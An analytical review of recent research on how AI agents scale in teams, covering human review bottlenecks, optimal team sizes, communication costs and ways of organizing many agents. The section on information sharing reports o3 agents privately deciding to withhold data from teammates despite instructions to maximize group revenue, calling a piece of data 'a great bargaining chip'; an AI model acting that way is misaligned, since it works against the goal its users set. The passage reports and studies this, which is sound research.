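Liang offers a model in which human judgment limits how much agents can do. A task consists of many small decisions, and the agent can't predict what the person wants for some share of them, which he calls novel. A person has to specify those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and break the task into pieces. The model rests on five assumptions:

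- Decisions are roughly independent. If one general instruction settles many of them, the person has less to specify.
- A fixed share of decisions is novel and the rest are routine. In reality an agent may guess some novel decisions correctly, which reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it.
- Somebody has to inspect the output. Automatic tests and proof checkers can remove much of this work.
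- The goals come from the person. An agent that pursues its own goals is outside the model.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task. If it did, fewer decisions would be novel as the work went on, and human effort could grow much more slowly than the task.

Under these assumptions, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort, however good the agent is. In Liang's simulation with 30 percent novel decisions, an ordinary agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a far more capable one needs 0.36. Specifying the novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of that 0.36. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality mostly restates the assumptions.

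He also adds coordination between people who each direct agents. With invented values, the fastest team for a given job shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with the strongest agents. This is mainly because there is less human work to share, but also because each person produces more for the others to integrate. If integration took no effort, the fastest team would still shrink to about 32.

Liang's more ambitious claim is that insight is serial, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the previous one. If insight takes 10 percent of research time and agents make the rest almost instant, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, which would fit a century of progress into a decade.

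Liang's argument does not distinguish the order of the breakthroughs from the search for each one. Suppose a field needs ten breakthroughs in a row, and each attempt at the next one has a 1 percent chance of success. One researcher needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If 100 researchers make independent attempts in each round, and checking takes no time or effort, they need only about 16 rounds. The breakthroughs still come one after another, but the search for each takes much less time. The limit on the speedup then rises from 10 to about 630. If the 100 researchers are copies whose ideas vary only as much as those of three independent researchers, they need about 337 rounds, and the limit is about 30. Liang's conclusion therefore depends on how easily agents can check new ideas and how different their ideas are.

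Liang replies that being able to check an answer doesn't tell anyone what the correct answer is. That is true of a single attempt, but a team that can make many different attempts only needs to recognize a correct one. Liang accepts that AI can work without human guidance when a goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result. Mathematics often meets both conditions, and Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has solved open problems there. Liang's prediction that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" has therefore failed in mathematics. It holds up better in experimental biology, where testing an idea may take months.

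### Human review

When agents produce work faster than people can check it, adding agents only lengthens the review queue. If a reviewer can read 20 changes a day and each agent produces five, four agents take up all the reviewer's time. A hundred agents would leave 480 more changes unread each day. According to Tessl, the OpenAI team reached this point early on, when its third engineer joined.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report something similar from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and spent most of it on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

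Checking also uses some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the savings checking what the AI produced. For someone saving seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a separate analysis of ChatGPT use, found that scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required greater expertise.

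The survey's figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a loss, since a scientist with more hypotheses can choose better ones to test. But another thousand AI-generated hypotheses would do little for a laboratory that can't test the ones it has. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

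Agents can do some of the reviewing, and people may have little left to read where a test suite or proof checker can decide whether the work is correct. Where no such check is available, a reviewer that is a copy of the agent that did the work may overlook the same mistake. A different model may catch more, but different models also share errors, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

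## When does adding AI agents to one task stop helping?

Adding agents helps most when a task divides into separate parts, and can seriously hurt performance when each step depends on the one before. Where researchers have measured a best team size, it has usually been below ten. That isn't a general limit, because the experiments define a loss differently and most used models that are now generations old. In every experiment, the whole team starts at the same time, so the results bear on Brooks's wider claim about large teams, not his law about adding workers to a late project.

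### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the teams had three working agents, organized in one of four ways:

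- Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an extra agent called the orchestrator divided the work, then checked and combined the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debated for three rounds and settled on an answer.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but the workers could also talk to one another.

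A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. The last two columns of the table show the change in success rate relative to one agent. On the finance questions, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9 percent with one agent to 63.1 percent with the best type of team, a relative gain of 81 percent.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
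|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs done by typing commands to a computer | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
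| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The finance questions divide naturally into separate tasks. To assess a merger, one agent can read the company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another. In one example from the paper, it still hadn't searched broadly enough by the seventh turn.

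PlanCraft tasks consist mostly of steps that must be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent takes three steps. It looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite on a grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the materials check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent was needed. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the job.

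The 70 percent loss is an extreme case from the independent teams. Nobody compared their outputs or voted on them, so the figure partly reflects a poor way of combining the work. Even the best type of team lost 39 percent.

All four types of team did slightly worse than one agent on software faults, the task closest to Brooks's subject. Each model attempted only 20 of these tasks, too few to measure a small difference. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work, a much larger effect.

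Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This is plausible because a team has less to gain where one agent already does well. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The statistical term that represents the rule is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better remains significant, but it doesn't establish a point at which extra agents stop helping. WorkBench is also an exception to the rule, because a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and the best type of team still did slightly better.

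### How communication grows with the team

A single agent in these experiments took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4 turns, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, with n as the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

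According to this formula, going from five agents to ten roughly triples the number of turns, to about 157. Turns therefore grow faster than the team, which doubles, but slower than the number of pairs, which more than quadruples. The budget in these experiments averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, which gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn. Spread over 157 turns, the same budget would leave about 30 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence.

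The prediction for ten agents is an extrapolation, because the data behind the curve come from teams of at most four agents, including the orchestrator. Within that range, three workers needed between 11 and 44 turns, depending on how their communication was organized. The shortage of tokens per turn also depends on the fixed budget, and a user who can pay more could give every agent as many tokens as it needs.

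Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With an orchestrator, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents, and its decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's. Performance levelled off or fell within the tested range for both models, but two models aren't enough to establish a best team size.

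### Splitting up the information

In most of these tasks, one agent could have done the whole job. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made communication necessary by dividing each problem's data among 2 to 100 agents. For instance, if 20 agents each hold 50 numbers, none can find the largest of the 1,000 without hearing from the others.

The 30 problems were divided into three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each agent can reduce its data to a short result, such as the largest number in it, and send that to one collector. At the second, an agent mostly needs results from its neighbours in a chain, as in calculating a running total. At the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting a long list.

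Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that had all the data. The table lists the single agent's success rate, then the team's, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Agents in the team | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82% | 90%, 62% | 80%, 41% |
| 10 | 77%, 51% | 73%, 22% | 60%, 9% |
| 50 | 33%, 18% | 30%, 6% | 27%, 0% |
| 100 | 20%, 10% | 13%, 5% | 10%, 0% |

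Teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's. For teams of 50, the rate was 46 percent lower at the first level and 80 to 100 percent lower at the two harder levels. The single agent also does worse in the comparisons with larger teams, because the amount of data grows with team size, so the 100 percent loss is a fall from 27 percent to zero.

The exact losses are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The two-agent results in its table average 62 percent, but its overall summary gives 34 percent for the same model and team size. If the lower figure is right, two agents lost about 61 percent on average.

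This is a severe test for several reasons. The single agent starts with all the data, while the team has to put it together. Nobody is in charge, so the agents have to organize themselves. A run also succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. If each agent independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, two agents would both be right 98 percent of the time, but 100 agents would all be right only 37 percent of the time. In one run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on an answer and the rest submitted 11 other answers, so the run would have failed even if the 86 were right. An engineer with a real problem of this kind would need only one correct answer, and would probably collect the data with an ordinary program.

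Liu and colleagues reviewed about 300 runs, some of which failed in more than one way. In 37 percent of the runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. In one team of 100, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In 30 percent of runs, the agents ended with different answers, and in 29 percent they received all the data but made a mistake in the calculation.

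Brooks expected people in large teams to spend too much time communicating, but these agents may have communicated too little. The paper's figures for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most successful of its three models, imply that each agent sent about three messages in a team of two and about 14 in a team of either 20 or 100. Fourteen messages are plenty for finding the largest number, where each agent needs to send only one message to a collector, but probably too few for sorting a list that every agent must know in full.

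### When agents keep information to themselves

Agents can also fail to share what they know even when they lose nothing by sharing it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, distributed 100 pieces of information among ten agents. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the pieces. Agents could see who held each piece, ask for it and send copies without penalty. Their instructions were to maximize the whole group's revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

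A simple program always requests what it needs, sends what others request and submits finished tasks. In 20 rounds, it completed 204 tasks with 10 agents and 400 with 20. The total rose because each new agent brings two more tasks, so doubling the number of agents also doubled the available work. This is closer to Gustafson's case of a growing job than to Brooks's project of fixed size.

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of the maximum, 10 agents | Share of the maximum, 20 agents |
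|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 37% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 30% | 27% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 6% | 7% |

Seven of the eight models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, but six of the eight achieved a smaller share of what was possible. The exception, DeepSeek-R1, completed no more tasks with 20 agents, although its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. Most models also sent more messages per completed task, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 3.5 to 5.9.

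The shares in the table are a better guide to the decline than the pipeline efficiency Yadav and colleagues report, which falls much more steeply, from 99.8 percent with ten agents to 73.2 percent with 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The efficiency figures for ten and 20 agents can't be compared. With ten agents, they are the share of tasks an agent submitted out of those it had all the information for, but with 20 they match the number of completed tasks divided by 400.

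To find out why teams fell short, the researchers had a program handle either the requests for information or the replies. When the program answered every request, teams of ten o3 agents completed 95 percent of the maximum, so the agents could clearly do the tasks. When the program made the requests and the agents had to reply, the teams completed only 15 percent. Some o3 agents wrote in their private notes that they would hold information back, and one called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for.

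Brooks's account of the work lost to coordination doesn't include workers who understand the goal but still don't help. The loss from their not helping may also be easier to reduce than the others. A small bonus for each piece of information an agent shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Stating the best policy explicitly in the instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Part of the apparent limit on team size may therefore be a problem with the instructions or rewards.

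### Counting the agents that add something new

Even agents that never communicate can waste work by producing the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this duplication with an effective number of agents, which is the number of fully independent agents whose answers would be as varied as the team's. They named their formula after the Ringelmann effect in human groups, but it describes how similar the answers are, not effort.

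The starting point is a formula from Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965), the same one that gave the number of independent copies when models share errors. N agents count as

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how much the agents' answers agree. At zero they are independent, and at one they are all the same. The new step is to let ρ change with the size of the team:

ρ = c × N^(−β)

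The parameter c sets the overall level of agreement, and β sets how quickly agreement falls as the team grows. If β is zero, agreement is the same at every team size, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps rising, but more slowly than the team. If β is one or more, the effective number rises roughly in proportion to the team.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in teams of up to 30. When the agents debated difficult multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was zero. Thirty agents therefore count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.85), or about 1.2. Three agents count as 1.1, so the other 27 add almost nothing. Even a million agents would count as less than 1.2.

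The result was different for arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer can be any number. When each agent reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others', c was 0.34 and β was about 0.25, so thirty agents were equivalent to 5.8 independent agents. When the agents debated instead, that number fell to 1.8 because they copied one another.

But communication was not always the cause. On the multiple-choice questions, agents that never communicated (c = 0.93) were at least as repetitive as those that debated. Better communication can't fix this repetition, but a more varied team can help. In debate, mixing three model families lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54, which raises the limit from about 1.2 to 1.9.

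A team can perform well and still have a low effective number, since thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one. On the arithmetic problems, a single answer was right about 10 percent of the time. Debate added 16 percentage points and private reconsideration added 18, so the two methods were almost equally accurate despite effective numbers of 1.8 and 5.8. The main difference was that debate took more computation, because agents have to read one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest three to five agents, each reconsidering its own answer, for questions the model usually gets right, and about ten for harder ones.

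### The cheapest team, per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for an efficient team size for building software. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The agents ran on a version of Kimi K2 and had fixed roles such as architect, engineer and project manager.

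The number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The only exception was a film-ticket booking system, where the lowest point was six agents. Wu and colleagues call the range around eight agents efficient and attribute the later rise to coordination.

Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency, though, because it would fall even if the extra agents did nothing. If one agent uses 64,000 tokens to build an application while seven others sit idle, the average is only 8,000. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent built each application with the fewest tokens.

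Suppose an application needs 64,000 tokens however many agents build it, and coordination among n agents adds 1,000 × n². The average per agent is lowest with eight:

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| 32 | 1,088,000 | 34,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the results. Eight agents cost about twice as much as one for the same application. The extra cost could be worth paying if they finished much sooner or built something better, but tokens per agent measures neither speed nor quality. The low point near eight agents therefore doesn't show that eight is the best number.

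### A surgical team of agents

Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce coordination with a design based on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator agent divides the job, gives the pieces to specialists in areas such as design, coding and testing, and combines their work. The specialists rarely exchange messages with each other, so the number of communication channels grows in proportion to the team's size.

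The coordinator resembles a manager more than Brooks's surgeon, who designed and wrote the whole program with support from the rest of the team. The specialists produce the parts, and the coordinator has to make them fit together. This arrangement reduces communication but gives up much of the conceptual integrity that Brooks wanted from a single author.

The researchers tested it on five web applications and compared it with MetaGPT, a system of specialized agents, and with Claude Code. The tests used an older model, moonshot-v1-8k.

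| Comparison | Required functions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 136 seconds |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 24 seconds |
| Surgical team, separate test | 86% | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82% | 160 seconds |

The surgical team built much more of each application than MetaGPT, but took almost six times as long and used four times as many tokens. Its applications were slightly more complete than Claude Code's, but it was about a third slower. Most of that difference came from one inventory system, which took the surgical team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225. On the other four applications, the surgical team was about 6 percent slower.

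The paper reports nearly equal token use for the surgical team and Claude Code, but one of the figures behind that comparison is hard to believe. It lists 1,174 tokens for an inventory system in which Claude Code wrote 1,070 working lines, about one token per line.

Wu and colleagues showed that their surgical team design can build small applications. They didn't vary the size of the team, so they didn't show that the design lets more agents work together before performance declines, which was the reason for adopting it.

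### Different kinds of loss

The results are hard to combine because each study compares its teams with something different.

| Study | Number of agents | What counts as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Solving fewer tasks than one agent with the same computing budget |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 100 | Solving fewer problems than one agent that has all the data |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 1 to 30 | Giving answers that repeat those of other agents |
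| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | Using more tokens per agent |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Completing a smaller share of the tasks that perfect cooperation would allow |

The same team can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. When a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents grew from 10 to 20, it completed 82 percent more tasks but a smaller share of the maximum. The larger team would suit someone who mainly wants more output, but it might not suit someone paying for each agent.

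Kim and colleagues' measure is the most useful for deciding whether to use a team on a fixed budget. It is less useful to someone with a deadline and enough money to give each agent a full budget of its own. The five studies barely cover finishing time, the subject of Brooks's law. Wu and colleagues timed their surgical team, but none of the studies shows how finishing time changes as the number of agents grows.

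### Do stronger models lose less?

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1, which Bertalanič and Fortuna used, date from 2024. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 date from 2025, and most have had several successors. The exact team sizes at which these models performed best are unlikely to apply to current ones.

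Stronger models seem to lose a smaller share of their success rate as agents are added when the task is to assemble scattered information. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time with two agents, GPT-OSS-120B 34 percent, and Qwen3-Next-80B 17 percent. With 100 agents, they kept 30, 19, and 8 percent of those rates, respectively. Three models are a small sample, but this order fits the idea that better reasoning helps agents judge when they have enough information.

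Stronger models duplicate each other's answers more. On the multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 for the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.96 for the one with 32 billion. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, five debating agents counted as 1.02 agents. This is partly because models that are usually right will usually agree, but asking more copies the same question is still a poor use of a strong model.

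In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, models' willingness to help did not increase with their ability. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of the maximum with ten agents, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent. Cooperation depends on how developers train a model and on its instructions, so it won't necessarily improve as models get better at other things.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on finding information across websites. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45 percent of tasks alone and 48 percent with the best type of team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. The older models had gained only 9 percent on average on this benchmark, so the new Gemini models benefited more from teams than their predecessors. The comparison somewhat favors the new models, because it uses the best of four team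 types for each one. GPT-5.2's three-point gain could also easily be chance. Even so, the two Gemini models gained too much to fit a simple rule that better models don't benefit from teams. All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, and the two that did worse alone gained the most from teams.

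## How should a fixed number of AI agents be organized?

Someone with 100 AI agents and one task can have each agent work alone, put them all in a single team or divide them into several teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on tasks where a computer can score every attempt, and several small teams usually did best. Agents that share findings can improve one another's work, but they also copy one another, and keeping the teams separate limits how far the copying spreads.

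### One hundred agents, three arrangements

When agents work alone, the usual method is best-of-N: run N independent attempts and keep the one the verifier scores highest. If five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, one chosen at random averages 5.4, the better of two chosen at random averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. An extra attempt can't lower the best score, but the gains soon shrink. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 50 independent agents achieved at least 81 percent of the improvement that 100 did.

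The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. The 12 tasks included finding the source of groundwater pollution, filling in missing steps of a formal mathematical proof and writing fast kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). On most tasks, each agent had 12 hours and could submit work for scoring many times. Team members could post and read notes on a forum, but they had no roles or manager. A team's score was the best result of any member.

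Every agent worked on the whole task, so the ten teams were competing, and the user would discard nine of the ten results. Brooks's 20 surgical teams, in contrast, would each have built a different part of one system, and the surgeons would have had to make the parts fit. Competing teams don't need to coordinate, but they deliberately duplicate one another's work, which makes sense only when the user needs a single best answer.

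When 100 agents were split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain over all 12 was 27 percent, but it drops to about 12 percent without the proof task, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on only four tasks, because running it takes a lot of hardware at once. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8 to 30 percent. The single team's average score also fell on all four tasks when it grew from 64 to 100 agents. On two of them, it scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

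The table gives the best score for two of these tasks. In Graph Node Classification, agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, and the maximum score is 100. In KDA Chunk Forward, they write a kernel, and the score is how many times it runs per millisecond.

| How 100 agents were organized | Graph Node Classification | KDA Chunk Forward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents alone | 81.5 | 11.8 |
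| 20 teams of 5 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| 10 teams of 10 | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

Ten is not always the best team size. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 both got the maximum score. On three other tasks, teams of three to five did best when there were only 20 to 50 agents to divide.

The evidence about very large teams is thin, because Wang and colleagues ran a team of 100 only once or twice per task. Even if the extra 36 agents made no difference, the score would fall on all four tasks by chance one time in 16. The forum's index also showed the largest teams only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while teams of up to ten saw everything, so a better forum might have helped. The figures for ten teams of ten are also less certain than they look, since each is the best result from only about ten team runs. The pattern across 12 tasks is more convincing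 than the size of the gain on any one of them.

### Why ten teams can beat a hundred agents

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N).

- μ is the mean score of one attempt.
- σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much attempts vary.
- a(N) is a factor that depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200.

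An attempt can be one agent or a whole team. A team of ten uses up ten agents, so 100 agents provide either 100 attempts or ten. For Graph Node Classification, the calculation is:

| | 100 agents alone | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Factor, a(N) | 2.51 | 1.54 |
| Predicted best | 52.1 + 29.6 = 81.7 | 79.0 + 13.1 = 92.1 |
| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

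The model predicts that the teams will do 12.7 percent better than the independent agents, and the measured gain was about 17 percent. The teams gain 16.5 points less from choosing the best attempt, but their mean is 26.9 points higher. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from choosing and would have to average about 92 to match the prediction for ten teams.

The case for teams gets stronger as the number of agents grows. If team scores vary as much as single agents' scores, the average team of ten has to beat the average agent by 1.30 standard deviations to be worthwhile with 20 agents, by 0.97 with 100 and by 0.73 with 1,000. The bar falls because putting 20 agents in teams of ten cuts the number of independent attempts from 20 to two, which lowers the expected best score much more than cutting it from 1,000 to 100.

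The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its predictions are poor when scores are far from normally distributed. In a task about placing advertisements on a grid, some agents failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 17.9. The model then predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 107 on a scale that ends at 100, but the actual figure was 77.3. The model is useful for understanding the trade-off, but a user can't rely on its forecasts without checking how the scores are distributed.

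It also suggests when a stronger model is worth its price. Ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, whose scores are higher on average but vary less. With a budget that would cover five GPT-5.6-sol agents, Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. Brooks preferred a few excellent programmers to many ordinary ones, but neither approach was clearly better on these tasks.

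Stronger models may also gain less from teams. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams did better than independent agents on three of eight tasks and tied on three others. On the proof task, where teams had nearly tripled Qwen's score, DeepSeek's independent agents scored about one point higher than its teams.

### How much sharing adds

A team of ten agents would usually beat one agent even if its members never communicated, because it has ten chances to do well. On Graph Node Classification, one agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten that communicated averaged 79.0. The ten chances therefore account for 17.0 points of the team's advantage, and communication accounts for the other 9.9.

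Sharing didn't always help. On four of the 12 tasks, the average team of ten did worse than the best of ten agents working alone. On one of those tasks, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little worth sharing. An agent on a team also used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent, so a team can cost more than the same number of agents working alone.

Sharing had a larger effect in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k independent ones. Four agents that shared a directory of files also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. The smallest known human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best program from four independent agents was 3,160. Sharing probably helps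 most on problems like these, where one agent's breakthrough lets the others get past the same obstacle.

Agents can also share finished solutions without exchanging messages. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, eight agents take part in 30 past machine-learning competitions. Each has its own GPU. A central program keeps all their solutions and repeatedly gives an agent an earlier one to improve, or occasionally two to combine. After 72 hours, the system ranked above 76 percent of the human competitors on average. When the eight agents started every solution from scratch, the figure was 65 percent, close to the 64 percent that one agent reached with the full method. But this comparison exaggerates the value of sharing between agents, because agents that start from scratch also can't build on their own earlier work.

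### Copying and variety

Wang and colleagues found that most forum posts described what an agent had tried and the score it got, with tags such as WIN or FAIL. A report of a failure can save nine other agents from repeating it. On the groundwater task, 86 percent of teams also began announcing experiments before running them, although nobody had told them to. This prevented only some of the duplication. In two runs they could check, 43 percent of the announcements were for settings nobody had tried, which the announcing agent then tested within two minutes, but about a third were for settings a teammate had tested minutes earlier.

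The forum also encouraged copying. In one team of nine, six agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying gives a small team a better starting point, but in a team of 100 it may lead nearly everyone to abandon other ideas. Ten separate teams can pursue up to ten different ideas. The falling scores of the largest teams fit this explanation but don't prove it.

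Another way to preserve variety is to give agents different roles. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents to write fast kernels: working independently, sharing findings, and sharing findings with specialized roles. The roles gave each agent a research direction, background knowledge and procedures to follow, but every agent still worked on the whole task. The comparison covers seven model-task pairs, using OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Luna.

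Sharing without roles produced a faster kernel than independent work in five of the seven pairs, but increased running times by 31 and 13 percent in the other two. Sharing with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven. In one task with Luna, the kernel took 0.523 milliseconds with independent agents, 0.593 with sharing alone and 0.392 with sharing and roles. The system's leader could pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, so that the whole team wouldn't start working on it, but could send well-supported findings to any agent that might use them.

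The result is consistent, but each figure comes from a single run, and the arrangements may have used different amounts of computing. The researchers also didn't measure how different the agents' ideas were, so the roles may have helped by supplying useful knowledge rather than by preserving variety.

### Managers and flat teams

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with a manager. One agent planned the work and assigned it to the other nine, who reported back but couldn't communicate with one another. On the three tasks with usable results, managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents, however many agents there were. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

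The manager became a bottleneck, as a person with too many subordinates does. Workers had to wait for assignments and could share discoveries only through the manager. But the experiment both added a manager and removed the forum, so it doesn't show how a manager would affect a team whose members could still talk to each other.

Flat teams rarely produced a leader of their own. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In one of those five, an agent on a team of five divided up the search, settled a disagreement by running a test and told its teammates when to submit. The others followed its instructions, but one of them spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth out of ten.

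Central coordination seems to do less harm when agents don't have to wait for it. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the leader advises agents without interrupting their experiments, and the agents can look up each other's public records directly. In AIRA2, the central program uses a formula to choose an earlier solution and sends it to an agent as soon as one is free. Both systems performed well, but neither study compared its coordinator with a flat team.

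### Exploring and checking

A more elaborate organization can also help. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues propose using research on human organizations to design systems of agents. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

| Organization | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
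| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% |
| Phased organization | 18 | 78% |

In the phased organization, agents explore different approaches, and a team checks each promising answer. The exploration probably accounts for part of its advantage. Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin", and stick with it even if it leads nowhere. Independent agents don't influence one another, but they can't use one another's discoveries. Working in phases lets agents look for different ideas before they concentrate on one.

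The checking may matter just as much. An agent writing a kernel can use the scorer to see whether a change made the kernel faster, but an agent working on a hard mathematics problem usually has no such feedback and may stop at an answer that is wrong but looks convincing. A team that searches for mistakes provides some of that feedback. If this is the main reason for the gain, phases would help less on Wang and colleagues' tasks, where most agents could already test their work while working.

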